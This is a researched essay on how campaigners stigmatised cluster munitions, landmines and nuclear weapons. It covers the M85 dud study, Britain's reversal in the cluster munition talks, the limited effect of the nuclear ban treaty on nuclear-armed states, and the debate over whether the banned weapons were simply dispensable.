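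That position depended on the bomblets' failure rate, which campaigners had been asking about. In March 2006 the defense ministry told Landmine Action, a British campaign group, that 2.3 percent of the bomblets had failed in a 2005 trial. It then combined this result with earlier factory acceptance tests, where the rate was 0.74 percent, and reported an overall rate of 1.9 percent. In November 2007 the ministry told Richard Moyes, the group's policy manager, that British commanders in Iraq had assumed a rate of 0.74 percent.

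At a failure rate of 0.74 percent, the shells fired in Iraq would have left about 760 unexploded bomblets. Knut Furunes, a Norwegian bomb disposal expert who served under British command there, remembered finding two to four per shell, which implies a total of 4,000 to 8,000. His recollection is weak evidence because nobody kept systematic records, but it suggests that the actual number was at least five times as high.

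*Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique* (Petrova, 2018) describes this way of arguing. In an immanent critique, campaigners compare the justification a government already offers with what happens in practice. The laws of war already require commanders to weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage, so campaigners did not have to persuade the British army to reject those laws. A commander who assumes a failure rate several times too low misjudges that balance by his own standard.

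*Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement*, her 2016 article on the British case, describes how Britain turned from "spoiler" into "champion" of the ban. Britain entrapped itself by joining the Oslo commitment, which meant accepting that harm to civilians could make a cluster munition unacceptable, and by defending the M85 as reliable, which meant it had accepted a standard that the weapon could fail to meet.

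Norway had also been held to its own words. In July 2004 its diplomats told the CCW that Norway would accept no more than 1 percent duds from any bomblet, whatever the climate or terrain. When the Norwegian army tested its M85s in 2006, an average of 1.11 percent were duds. The government suspended their use and later led the campaign for a treaty.

### Counting duds in Lebanon

The war in Lebanon gave campaigners a chance to check how the M85 performed in combat. Grethe Østern, an adviser at the mine-clearing aid organization Norwegian People's Aid, had the idea for a study. Borrie records that she had been thinking since May 2006 about how to discredit percentage failure rates as a test of what was acceptable. She worked on it with Colin King, a former British Army bomb disposal officer, and Ove Dullum, chief scientist at Norway's defense research establishment. The Norwegian foreign ministry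 paid for the work and Moyes edited it. The study's methods are open to inspection, though none of this makes it neutral.

King, Dullum and Østern (2007) used a simple method in *M85*. Clearance teams searched strike sites on and below the surface and counted the unexploded bomblets. They then counted the empty shells and other large parts to work out how many bomblets had arrived, since each shell carries 49. Three sites yielded enough evidence for a firm failure rate.

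| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Unexploded | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East of Aytarun | 4 at most | 196 | 19 | At least 9.6% |
| South-east of Aytarun | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

Those eight shells left 42 duds, including one that had already killed a goat. At the claimed rate of 1 percent, they would have left about four.

The sample of eight shells is small and skewed. Clearance teams only heard about places where someone had found a dud, so the survey missed any shell that left none. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, about six shells in ten would leave no duds, and a survey of the other four would show a rate of around 2.6 percent. The surveyors found a rate four times that, so the skew alone is unlikely to explain it. After a brief visit to a different site, another clearance group estimated a rate of only 1.5 to 3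 percent, but it expected to find more duds and recommended a fuller search.

King and colleagues left out shells that had hit the ground unopened or opened too low, because the M85 bomblets had not caused those failures. This lowered the M85's measured failure rate, but the distinction doesn't matter to a farmer. When they included such shells at Bafliyah, a quarter of the bomblets there had failed.

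They could also explain why the self-destruct mechanism did so little. It works only after the bomblet has armed, which takes a long sequence of small mechanical steps as the bomblet spins through the air. A bent part or a torn ribbon stops the sequence, and then neither fuse can work. Both fuses also share one detonator. About half the duds from normally opened shells in Lebanon were fully armed, so both systems had failed.

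The Norwegian tests had hidden this weakness because the army fired its shells at flat, hard gravel, where the main fuse nearly always works. Only 35 of the 9,408 bomblets needed the backup self-destruct mechanism, and it failed in nine of them. Without the mechanism, the failure rate would have been 1.38 percent instead of 1.11.

The study found that the M85 left far fewer duds than the older American bomblets Israel had used in the same war, although King and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from the self-destruct mechanism. A government defending the weapons could reasonably have argued that a failure rate of 10 percent was better than one of 25 percent. King and colleagues replied that so many bomblets had been used in southern Lebanon that even a 1 percent failure rate would have left some 40,000 live ones.

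### Why the numbers made the stigma stronger

Technical argument can weaken a stigma by dividing a weapon into respectable and disreputable kinds. The makers hoped for this, and Petrova cites a 2003 *Boston Globe* headline about one of them, "Making a more humane bomb". A government that can say it owns the good kind is no longer embarrassed by photographs of injuries caused by the bad kind. The M85 study removed this defense. Østern and her colleagues had picked the bomblet that Britain and Norway held up as the gold standard, rather than an old American one whose faults were hardly disputed, so the M85's failure counted against every similar weapon of poorer quality.

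The study was also well timed, because King and his colleagues presented it in Vienna in December 2007, just as the negotiators were changing the form of the draft treaty. The Lima draft had banned "prohibited cluster munitions", so governments could argue about which ones were prohibited. Leaders of the Cluster Munition Coalition, the international alliance of campaign groups, feared that the seven governments steering the talks would give in to the Like-minded and split the weapon into good and bad types. On October 26 Thomas Nash, one of those leaders, wrote to urge each of the seven to define the whole category, ban it, and make anyone who wanted an exception argue for it.

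Under the Vienna draft, states would undertake "never under any circumstances" to use cluster munitions. The definition ended with a list of exclusions lettered (a), (b) and (c), each followed only by three dots. To have the M85 excluded, Britain and its allies now needed evidence that it was safe for civilians, but the best available study indicated the opposite. Borrie judges that this study perhaps had more immediate impact than any other in the process. He also thinks it settled who carried the burden of proof, though the draft had already partly done so.

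The ICRC had called for an end to "inaccurate and unreliable" cluster munitions. In Vienna, France, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Britain, all among the Like-minded, cited this call to argue that accurate and reliable ones must be acceptable. The ICRC's delegates answered that the words described what was wrong with nearly all existing cluster munitions, and were not a standard for exempting some.

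Meanwhile, the campaign continued to make its moral case. In October 2007 Serbia hosted a conference for countries affected by cluster munitions, where survivors spoke, among them two Serbian deminers injured while clearing bomblets. Handicap International, an aid organization, helped a group of survivors take part in later meetings as campaigners, though some colleagues worried that this would exploit the survivors. The organization had also counted casualties worldwide, and 98 percent of the 13,306 it could confirm were civilians, although armies may report their own losses less openly.

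Borrie had watched survivors attend CCW meetings too, where they sat at the back with the other campaigners, spoke at the end of the session, and were met with embarrassed silence. He found their testimony hard to bear and distrusted his own reaction to it. In the Norwegian-led talks, delegates who wanted to set the emotion aside and discuss engineering were faced with the M85 figures, which led to the same conclusion as the testimony.

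### The exception that survived

Campaigners did not win a ban on every weapon that releases submunitions. Germany and France wanted to keep artillery shells that release two large submunitions, each with sensors to find a vehicle and attack it. The final treaty does not count a weapon as a cluster munition if it has fewer than ten submunitions and each one weighs more than four kilograms, can engage a single target, and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features. Two existing shells, one German and one French-Swedish, met these conditions.

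This was still a distinction between good and bad munitions, though much narrower than the one Britain had wanted. It caused a row inside the campaign. The Coalition's headquarters in Dublin displayed a huge banner demanding "NO exceptions, NO delays and NO loopholes", but its negotiators reported that they had accepted some. They thought the deal was better than they had dared to hope, because it outlawed nearly every cluster munition that the participating states had in service. Many ordinary campaigners felt let down, because they had spent months persuading Tee-total governments to refuse any exclusion. Moyes and Nash spent a difficult morning answering them.

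The exception made it easier for two big military powers to join, as the French case shows. In 2005 a French general had said that giving up submunitions would greatly reduce France's capacity to defend its territory on land. France announced during the Dublin talks that it would scrap its cluster rockets, and when it signed the treaty it also withdrew a self-destructing artillery bomblet, but it kept the sensor shell.

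### Who decided in London

When the Dublin conference opened on May 19, 2008, Britain still had a long list of demands. It wanted to keep the M73, a bomblet that its attack helicopters fired in rockets, and it supported a transition period in which states could still use banned weapons. It also wanted to protect its alliance with the United States, which had refused to attend. British officials feared prosecution if American forces used cluster munitions in a joint operation or stored them on British soil.

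The press followed the talks closely, helped by a steady supply of stories from the Coalition, Landmine Action and Oxfam. *The Times* ran the headline "Cluster bombs don't work and must be banned" on the opening day. On May 21 the prime minister's office issued a statement supporting the aims of the talks. Two days later nearly 60 delegations spoke one after another against any transition period. By the following Tuesday the British ambassador, John Duncan, was spending much of his day on the phone to London.

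That night *The Guardian* reported that Britain would scrap all its cluster bombs, and Gordon Brown confirmed it on Wednesday. He said he had told his negotiators to support a ban on all of them, "including those currently in service by the UK". Britain also dropped its demand for explicit language on foreign stockpiles. It had already secured an article that lets parties take part in military operations with states outside the treaty. The Coalition called that article the only stain on the text.

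Borrie thinks the British government made its real choice in the middle of the first week, when the prime minister's office went public, and spent the remaining days getting the best terms it could. He infers this because Britain dropped several objections on the same evening. The evidence is good but circumstantial, and it doesn't show what Brown's advisers told him. Either way, the prime minister made the decision, on matters that the lawyers and diplomats in Dublin lacked the authority to settle.

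Entrapment accounts well for the decision to give up the M85. The government had defended it as reliable, and that claim turned out to be false. Entrapment accounts less well for the M73, which King and colleagues had not studied in Lebanon. If Britain had only been following the evidence, it could have conceded the M85 and fought to keep the M73. Brown gave up both, which suggests he saw more to gain that way. Petrova's second term, enticement, fits this decision. A government that walked out would have faced accusations of abandoning civilians, while one that made a dramatic concession at the end could share the credit for a humanitarian victory.

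### Praise, and the states that stayed out

Petrova has argued that the early spread of both the landmine and cluster munition bans owed more to praise than to shame. She found that governments moved early because they wanted to be leaders, and that campaigners encouraged them by "naming and praising". The usual theory is that governments copy their peers and campaigners then shame the stragglers. Petrova also argues that opposition from the United States, Russia and China helped the bans. Middle-sized countries can more easily claim to lead a cause when the great powers have refused it.

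Her sources give a sense of how the praise worked. They include Thabo Mbeki's 1997 speech to a conference on a landmine-free Africa, research on how Norway pursues international standing, and a September 2008 Coalition press release headed "Africa Continues to Lead the Way on Cluster Bomb Ban". Borrie's history gives more examples. Hungary announced a moratorium at the Lima conference, Peru proposed a Latin American zone free of cluster munitions, and Austria's parliament passed a national ban the same week Vienna hosted the talks. In September 2007 Norway invited landmine treaty members to Oslo for the treaty's tenth anniversary, celebrated what they had achieved, and asked them to do it again. Attendance at the next conference was double that in Lima.

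All this happened before there was much of a norm to break, so shame can't explain it. But most of the new participants had no cluster munitions to give up, and their main contribution was to leave the Like-minded outnumbered. The Coalition also used shame as well as praise. In February 2008, during the Wellington conference, it accused nine governments of trying to weaken the draft on behalf of the United States. The hesitant allies were receiving praise and shame at the same time, so Britain's conversion does not show which had more effect.

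The countries that did not join are a harder test for the theory. Finland and Japan began the talks deeply attached to their stockpiles. Japan signed in December 2008, but Finland, which has a long border with Russia, did not. Latin American governments built a regional solidarity that isolated Brazil, which did not sign either. In November 2007 Russia told the CCW that the time was not ripe for negotiations, and China, India, Pakistan and South Korea took similar positions. None of these governments had endorsed a principle that campaigners could hold them to, and none seems to have wanted the praise.

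Ninety-four states signed the treaty in December 2008, according to *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions*, a paper by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. By July 2023, 111 states had ratified it, but Russia, Ukraine and the United States had not, according to IFHV (2023), a German institute for the study of the laws of war. Lithuania has since withdrawn. The treaty did not prevent the use of cluster munitions, even in its first summer. After the war between Russia and Georgia in August 2008, the European Union called on both countries to clear the remnants, according to Corsi in the *Harvard Human Rights Journal*. Human Rights Watch reported daily cluster attacks by Russian and Syrian forces in early 2016.

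The American case is more mixed. In 2007 Congress barred exports of cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 percent, writing into law the standard that negotiators in the Norwegian-led talks were about to discard. In 2016 the White House blocked a transfer of cluster bombs to Saudi Arabia after campaigners had publicized their use for years. Petrova considers the bans a real restraint on American policy. In July 2023, however, the Biden administration decided to send artillery cluster shells to Ukraine. Aid groups and some governments objected, though IFHV noted that the criticism was sometimes indirect.

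## Why has the nuclear ban treaty not moved the nuclear-armed states?

Britain gave up its cluster munitions after it joined the talks and endorsed a principle that campaigners could use against its own weapons. The campaign against nuclear weapons followed much the same plan, and in July 2017 governments voted 122 to 1 to adopt a treaty banning them. But none of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) took part in the negotiations, and none has joined the treaty. Together they now have more warheads available for use than they had in 2017.

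### Copying the landmine campaign

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 allows the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to keep nuclear weapons for the time being. In return, they promised to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. Many other governments came to doubt this promise, and the NPT's 2005 review conference disappointed disarmament groups. Three of these groups, including the International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, set up the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) in 2007, modeling it on the landmine campaign.

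ICAN's leaders had read the academic literature on how weapons become stigmatized and set out to apply it. Matthew Bolton, a political scientist who has taken part in ICAN's lobbying since 2014 and says he cannot be neutral about it, describes the plan in E-International Relations. The campaigners wanted to strip nuclear weapons of their mystique and class them with chemical weapons and landmines. One told him the aim was to present the bomb as "not a magic Other, but a really bad Other".

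Supporters of a ban could build on a statement from the 2010 NPT review conference, where the parties, including the five recognized nuclear powers, expressed deep concern at the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons. Norway, Mexico and Austria then hosted three conferences on those consequences, in Oslo in March 2013, Nayarit in February 2014 and Vienna in December 2014. Scientists, aid agencies and survivors spoke about what a nuclear explosion does. Bolton had seen survivors treated as objects of pity at earlier meetings, and ICAN wanted survivors to argue about policy. The subject also suited a general audience because, as Sauer and Reveraert note, people relate more easily to injuries than to the technicalities of deterrence theory.

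France, Russia, Israel and North Korea attended none of the three conferences. The United States and Britain attended only the one in Vienna, where China was informally present. In October 2016 a UN General Assembly committee voted to convene negotiations on a ban. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained and North Korea voted in favor.

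The treaty prohibits developing, testing, making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, as well as hosting another country's weapons or assisting any of these activities. Its preamble calls any use "abhorrent to the principles of humanity", which is the language of the older humanitarian bans. The text could be strict because no nuclear-armed state and only one NATO member took part in the negotiations. But the absence of nuclear-armed states also left campaigners with no reluctant owner of the weapons to persuade there. The United States had at least attended the landmine talks, and Britain those on cluster munitions.

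### What the campaigners expected

ICAN never claimed that the treaty would disarm states directly. Beatrice Fihn, its director at the time, expected a stronger norm to lead to domestic debate and then to policy change. She wrote that stigma creates perceptions that can be "incompatible with the identity a state wishes to hold in the world". In 2013, Fihn and Ray Acheson, another of ICAN's leaders, had argued that governments that care about their standing would find nuclear weapons less and less attractive.

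The treaty could also put pressure on American allies. The *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026*, published by Norwegian People's Aid, counts 33 "umbrella" states that rely on another country's nuclear weapons for their defense. All but Belarus, which relies on Russia, are aligned with the United States. An ally that joined the treaty would have to stop taking part in nuclear planning and remove any foreign nuclear weapons from its soil. Brad Roberts, a former senior American defense official, warned that this would significantly damage the American umbrella. His warning suggests that opponents had a military reason to fight the treaty, whether or not they felt any shame.

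More recent statements put more emphasis on how many states support the treaty. Kyrgyzstan's signature in September 2025 gave it the backing of a majority of the world's states. Melissa Parke, Fihn's successor, then described the countries that hold or endorse nuclear arsenals as a shrinking minority with "no right" to endanger everyone else, according to The Astana Times' *UN Nuclear Ban Treaty Gets Majority of States on Board*. In February 2026, *One Year In*, by Sanders-Zakre and Shelden of ICAN, advised other countries to follow that majority instead of hoping for the American president to lead. The majority may matter in the long run, but Fihn's sequence depended on voters in the countries that own the weapons.

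### A taboo on use, and none on ownership

Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist at Brown University, has argued that a taboo against using nuclear weapons, especially against using them first, developed even during the Cold War. But the taboo never covered possession. American leaders came to believe they should not use the weapons, she wrote in 1999, yet "they were not willing to give up nuclear deterrence". She was writing long before the ban treaty, but this distinction helps explain much of the nuclear-armed states' response to it. A government can accept everything the survivors say about Hiroshima and still keep its warheads, arguing that they prevent nuclear weapons from being used.

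Deterrence also makes the campaign's evidence less useful than the evidence against landmines or cluster bombs. Descriptions of burns and fallout do not embarrass a defense ministry that argues the results would be too terrible for anyone to risk, because worse effects should make deterrence work better. Researchers could check Britain's claim that its bomblets were reliable by counting the failures in Lebanon, but no one can count the wars that nuclear weapons prevented, if there were any. ICAN points to accidents and near misses, which show that keeping the weapons is dangerous. They can't show that the danger outweighs the benefit, which nobody has measured.

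Sauer and Reveraert add that many people in nuclear-armed countries see the weapons as a status symbol. In 2015 Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, wrote that without its nuclear submarines Britain would become "a kind of military capon". Charles de Gaulle saw the French bomb as a symbol of independence. The NPT reinforces the link with status, since the five states it recognizes as nuclear-armed are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council. It has stigmatized North Korea and other outsiders for acquiring the weapons without permission. Sauer and Reveraert therefore concluded in 2018 that the majority's abhorrence of nuclear weapons did not yet amount to a stigma, because the nuclear-armed states did not share it. They still thought the ban treaty could help to create one.

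Campaigners' best example of a nuclear-armed state that gave way to pressure is South Africa, which decided to dismantle its small arsenal at the end of the 1980s. President F. W. de Klerk reportedly called this essential to the country's move from "a pariah state" to an accepted member of the family of nations. But South Africa was a pariah mainly because of apartheid, and the bomb was a minor reason. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory after the Cold War, under pressure from Western governments that were keeping their own. These cases show that outside pressure can persuade a state to disarm when it badly wants something from those applying it, but no outsider has that kind of leverage over the United States or Russia.

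### How the owners answered

None of the nine nuclear-armed states has accepted the stigma, a response Adler-Nissen calls recognition, as West Germany did after 1945. The closest they have come is the shared language of 2010. In November 2016 Thomas Countryman, an American assistant secretary of state, also acknowledged that declarations and symbols "play a valuable role in raising consciousness", a polite statement that carried no commitment.

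Rejection best describes NATO's response. When the treaty opened for signature in September 2017, the allies said that a ban without the nuclear-armed states "will not be effective, will not reduce nuclear arsenals" and would not make any country safer. They presented themselves as more serious about disarmament than the treaty's supporters, and the treaty as a distraction, much as Austrians in 2000 had claimed to be the better democrats. They did not defend nuclear weapons as good in themselves.

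The United States, Britain and France were blunter. On the day of the vote, their UN ambassadors said in a joint statement, "We do not intend to sign, ratify or ever become party to it," and added that their legal obligations would not change. Sauer and Reveraert class this as rejection too, but the ambassadors also credited nuclear deterrence with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than 70 years. That claim is closer to counter-stigmatization, because it presents the discrediting attribute, possession of nuclear weapons, as a public service. Russia and China did not sign that statement, but in 2018 they and the three Western powers vowed never to join the treaty.

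Counter-stigmatization also involves condemning the accusers, which some diplomats did. Bolton heard officials from nuclear-armed states suggest that supporters of the treaty might make nuclear war more likely. A diplomat from an allied country scolded ICAN for "politicizing" survivors' testimony. In 2015 a Belarusian delegate worried that admitting more campaigners to disarmament talks would lead to topless women throwing mayonnaise from the gallery. ICAN's activists, for their part, told diplomats that they had blood on their hands, and called the allied states "weasels" so often that, according to Bolton, some of their diplomats took up the name themselves. They may have done so out of defiance or just as a joke, but it doesn't suggest that they felt ashamed.

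Governments may show more shame in what they avoid discussing. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and the European countries that store American bombs refuse to confirm it, although everyone in the field knows which countries they are. Sauer and Reveraert read this as stigma avoidance. But secrecy about weapons also has ordinary military reasons, and these policies are older than the campaign.

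### The ally that came to the talks

The Netherlands is the clearest case of domestic pressure working as planned, though only for a while. The peace organization PAX collected 40,000 signatures against nuclear weapons, enough under Dutch rules to force a parliamentary debate. The debate, held on April 28, 2016, lasted more than four hours, and members approved several motions in favor of a ban with support from both government and opposition parties. That August the Dutch delegation played a constructive part in a UN working group on disarmament. In October the Netherlands was the only NATO member to abstain in the vote on starting negotiations, while the others present voted against. In 2017 it was the only NATO member to attend the negotiations.

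The Netherlands joined the negotiations under public pressure, then cast the only vote against the treaty. The government could satisfy parliament by taking part, but signing would have meant breaking with NATO's nuclear policy and ending the storage of American weapons in the country. Norwegian People's Aid still lists the Netherlands among seven states that host foreign nuclear weapons, along with Belarus, Belgium, Germany, Italy, Turkey and Britain.

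In 2018 Sauer and Reveraert also pointed to official studies of the treaty in Norway, Italy, Sweden and Switzerland. None of the four has joined, though Norway had hosted the first humanitarian conference. Sauer and Reveraert thought Britain was the nuclear-armed state most likely to come under pressure, because Jeremy Corbyn, then the Labour leader, had said he would never order a nuclear strike, and the Scottish National Party opposed Britain's nuclear-armed submarines. Corbyn never became prime minister, and Britain now counts as hosting another country's nuclear weapons as well as having its own. Some banks and pension funds did stop investing in companies that make nuclear weapons, but they do not decide whether governments keep the weapons.

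### Can governments talk the public out of supporting a ban?

Fihn's sequence works only if voters who hear about the treaty support it and keep supporting it when their government argues against it. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022) tested this in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* with a national sample of 1,219 Americans. Some respondents saw no argument against the treaty. Others read either one of three criticisms that American officials had made or a message that opposition was common in a social group. All then said whether the United States should join.

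The effect sizes below come from *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, by Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), who reran the analysis on the original data. They found no errors that affected the conclusions and added the breakdown by gender.

| Message | Change in support, everyone (standard error) | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions: the treaty has weak enforcement and verification | −19.1 points (4.5) | −17.1 | −21.9 |
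| Security: the country needs its weapons against other nuclear powers | −17.0 points (4.5) | −7.5 | −27.6 |
| Group: others oppose the treaty | −10.4 points (4.5) | −4.2 | −17.6 |
| Norms: the treaty would undermine the NPT | −8.4 points (4.4) | +2.9 | −20.0 |

Without any message, about two-thirds of the sample supported joining, including 72.3 percent of women and 57.9 percent of men. A single paragraph on security or weak enforcement reduced that to just under half. The argument about undermining the NPT had the smallest effect, which was only borderline statistically significant. The gender figures need more caution because each of the five groups had only about 120 men and 120 women. Daarstad and colleagues remark that men who read the norms message became more likely to support the treaty, but a shift of 2.9 points in a group that size is noise. The gap between men and women on the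 security message is large enough to take more seriously.

Responses also varied by party, with Democrats moved most by the enforcement argument and Republicans by the security argument. The messages that worked were practical objections, much like NATO's, and officials did not need to persuade anyone that nuclear weapons were good. The messages made respondents less willing for their country to join the treaty but had little effect on how strongly they opposed nuclear arms in general. That is a problem for a campaign that depends on turning dislike of nuclear weapons into policy.

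The experiment probably overstates the message's effect outside a survey, since respondents answered right after reading a one-sided message, with no reply from ICAN. It also provides little evidence of how long the change lasts. But ICAN can't count on being able to reply last in an American debate either.

The same researchers got a very different result in Japan. Baron, Gibbons and Herzog (2020), in *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty*, surveyed 1,333 people and found that about 75 percent wanted Japan to join the treaty, 17.7 percent were opposed and 7.3 percent were undecided. Wide majorities in every demographic group were in favor. Neither the government's policy arguments nor social pressure turned the public against the treaty. Japan has survivors of two atomic bombings and decades of teaching about them, so its citizens had presumably heard the arguments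 before.

The researchers concluded that the Japanese government would not be able to hide from the treaty, but so far it has stayed out. A poll in the summer of 2021 found that 71 percent of the public but only 28 percent of members of parliament favored joining, according to APLN's *Grappling with the TPNW*. Fumio Kishida, who became prime minister that autumn and represented a constituency in Hiroshima, described the treaty as an end goal. Japan is still under American protection, and Norwegian People's Aid lists it among the countries where talk of acquiring nuclear weapons grew in 2025 and early 2026. Public support for the treaty was broad, stable and resistant to official arguments, which is all the theory requires of voters, but it did not change the policy. Japanese voters may agree with the treaty without choosing a government on that basis.

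### Membership and warheads in 2026

The treaty's first review conference met in New York from November 30 to December 4, 2026. By then the treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories that had not ratified it, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). No nuclear-armed or umbrella state was among them. At the end of 2025, Norwegian People's Aid counted 41 more states that voted for the treaty at the UN but had not joined it, and 44 that opposed it. Three-quarters of the opponents are in Europe, where only Austria, Ireland, Malta, San Marino and the Holy See are parties.

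The treaty has gained members slowly. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) shows that it fell behind the pace of four earlier treaties on weapons of mass destruction in early 2021, about three and a half years after it opened for signature. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine came a year later, so the war did not cause the slowdown, though it probably made it worse. A likelier explanation is that the most willing governments had already joined.

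At the treaty's first review conference, the parties adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. The declaration condemns "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts", as Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports. The parties also agreed on an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The members can help victims without the nuclear powers if they find the money.

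Norwegian People's Aid also tracks the arsenals, in a project funded by Austria's foreign ministry and managed by Grethe Østern, who had the idea of counting failed bomblets in Lebanon. At the start of 2026 the nine nuclear-armed states had an estimated 12,187 warheads, 144 fewer than a year earlier. The total fell only because Russia and the United States dismantled warheads they had already retired. The number available for military use rose by 141 to 9,745, the ninth annual increase in a row. About 4,000 of those were on missiles, on submarines or at bomber bases. China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia all expanded their arsenals in 2025, and in March 2026 France announced its first increase in decades. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired in February, leaving the two countries without binding limits for the first time since 1972.

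### Did the campaign harden the opposition?

The number of usable warheads reached its lowest point, 9,272, in 2017, the year governments adopted the ban. Critics had warned that the treaty would polarize governments and make the nuclear powers cling to their weapons, and Sauer and Reveraert accept that this could happen. Judging by the timing alone, it seems to have happened.

Resentment at being shamed by the treaty probably did not drive the nuclear build-up. Of the five states that enlarged their arsenals in 2025, only Russia had voted against the negotiations in 2016. China, India and Pakistan had abstained, and North Korea had voted for them. If resentment had been the cause, the increase should have appeared first in the United States, Britain and France, which complained the most and whose citizens ICAN most wanted to reach. France announced an increase nearly nine years after the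 treaty and four years into a war in Europe. Norwegian People's Aid, which supports the treaty and would be unlikely to blame it, attributes the build-up to changing relations among the major powers. The order of events supports that explanation.

The opposition also began before the treaty was drafted. The boycotts started in 2013, and the 2016 votes took place before any text had been negotiated. The NPT's review conferences have now failed to reach consensus three times in a row, starting in 2015.

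The campaign did change how some governments expressed their opposition. Before 2017 they mostly stayed away. Since then, as Herzog and colleagues describe, the American government has actively tried to discredit the treaty, and the survey results suggest that its arguments work. ICAN might fairly take these harder tactics as a sign that the treaty bothered its opponents. Among the allies, the larger change came after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Many umbrella states have since taken a bigger part in nuclear strike exercises, and several more have debated hosting foreign weapons. The treaty had given these governments a reason to feel awkward about relying on nuclear weapons, but the invasion gave them what they saw as a stronger reason to do so.

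## Was it stigma, or were the banned weapons dispensable?

Russia's invasion of Ukraine strained the older weapons bans too. Five European countries left the landmine treaty because they wanted to be able to use landmines again. Skeptics explain this by arguing that governments only ever gave up weapons their armies could do without, and called them shameful afterward. If they are right, campaigners get much of the credit for bans that were made possible by changes in warfare.

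### The case that usefulness decides

Petrova associates this view with realists, scholars who think governments act mainly on security and power. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Armies know roughly what a weapon is worth to them, and governments defer to that judgment when survival may be at stake.
2. A weapon's worth depends on threats, allies and substitutes, which campaigners cannot change.
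3. Governments agree to a ban once the weapon is worth little to them.
4. Condemning a weapon costs nothing once a government has lost interest in it, so the stigma follows from the decision and does not cause it.

The argument predicts that governments will take a weapon back when threats grow, and that stigma will not slow them down.

The treaties' exemptions fit this view well. The landmine treaty exempts mines that a soldier sets off by remote control and anti-vehicle mines, even those that explode when someone tampers with them. The cluster munition treaty exempts the sensor shells that Germany and France wanted to keep. The timing fits too. Petrova (2025), in *Humanitarian Arms Control I*, a teaching text for an EU-funded course, notes that immediate threats had receded after the Cold War, which let smaller states act without the great powers.

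Ordinary bombs and shells caused an estimated 280,000 civilian casualties between 2013 and 2023, about 25,000 a year, which is several times the recorded toll from mines and explosive remnants. More than 90 percent of the people they kill or injure are in populated areas. Campaigners formed a network on the problem in 2011, and in 2022 they got a political declaration that asks states to adopt policies restricting such attacks. Petrova counts 87 states that have endorsed it. No army can fight without shells, so nobody seriously proposed to ban them. Across these cases, the strictness of the rule corresponds more closely to whether armies can do without the weapon than to how many people it hurts.

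### What the armies said at the time

Petrova replies that armies did defend these weapons. Anti-personnel mines stop an enemy from removing anti-tank mines, protect positions, and steer attackers into places where gunfire can reach them. Armies designed cluster munitions for use against tank formations, airfields and moving troops, and 23 governments have used them since the Second World War. Petrova judges that armies valued cluster munitions more than landmines, and that cluster munitions caused a smaller humanitarian problem. France, the Netherlands and Australia, like Britain, resisted a full ban until the end of the talks, then ratified a treaty that outlawed cluster munitions they had recently acquired.

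Campaigners could argue for a ban without proving that the weapons were useless. Jody Williams, who coordinated the landmine campaign, granted in her Nobel lecture that a mine "might be militarily justifiable during the day of the battle", but objected that it would still be there after the war ended. Campaigners also shifted the burden of proof, so that a government wanting to keep mines had to show they were indispensable as well as useful, a test few weapons would pass. Whether a weapon counts as dispensable therefore depends partly on the campaign, although the realist argument treats it as settled beforehand.

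The realist argument can also become circular. If the only evidence that a government could spare a weapon is that it gave the weapon up, no case could count against the theory. A proper test requires evidence of what the army thought of the weapon before the decision.

Finland is the best example of a country giving up a weapon it thought it needed. It joined the landmine treaty in 2012, although Russia had refused to. Majamaa (2017), in *A Small Sacrifice for Security*, a report for the disarmament think tank BASIC, describes an overwhelming belief in Finland that the country's defense depended on mines. He argues that Finnish leaders joined because they saw their vital interests as tied to a strong and cohesive international community. Finland was also among the last EU members to join, so pressure from its peers probably counted. The strong version of the realist argument rules out such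 a decision, whatever the motive.

*Från umbärlig till nödvändig* ("From expendable to necessary", 2026), by Anna Savolainen of the Swedish Defence Research Agency, examines why Finland banned mines and later brought them back. She traces both decisions to several causes, including political shifts in the United States and Finland and Finland's demographic and economic conditions. The most important cause of the return was that the Finns reassessed Russian strategy and tactics after watching the war in Ukraine. That supports a weaker version of the realist argument, in which a government gives up a weapon it expects not to need for a while.

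Both positions fit a model in which a government keeps a weapon when *V* > *S*, where *V* is the weapon's military value and *S* is the damage that keeping it would do to the government's reputation and relations with other governments. The strong realist claim is that *S* is close to zero. Petrova claims that *S* can exceed *V* even when *V* is well above zero, as seems to have happened in Finland in 2012. Under either position, a government could return to the weapon if *V* rose far enough, so a return alone does not show which is right. Better evidence is how long governments hesitated, what they said, and which limits they accepted when they returned.

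### What governments did, and what they still promised

*Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) shows that the withdrawals followed a common timetable. In March 2025, ministers from the Baltic states and Poland jointly recommended leaving, and Finland's prime minister followed in April. All five governments filed their papers between June 27 and August 20, which started a six-month waiting period. The three Baltic exits took effect in December. Finland's took effect on January 10, 2026, and Poland's on February 20, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

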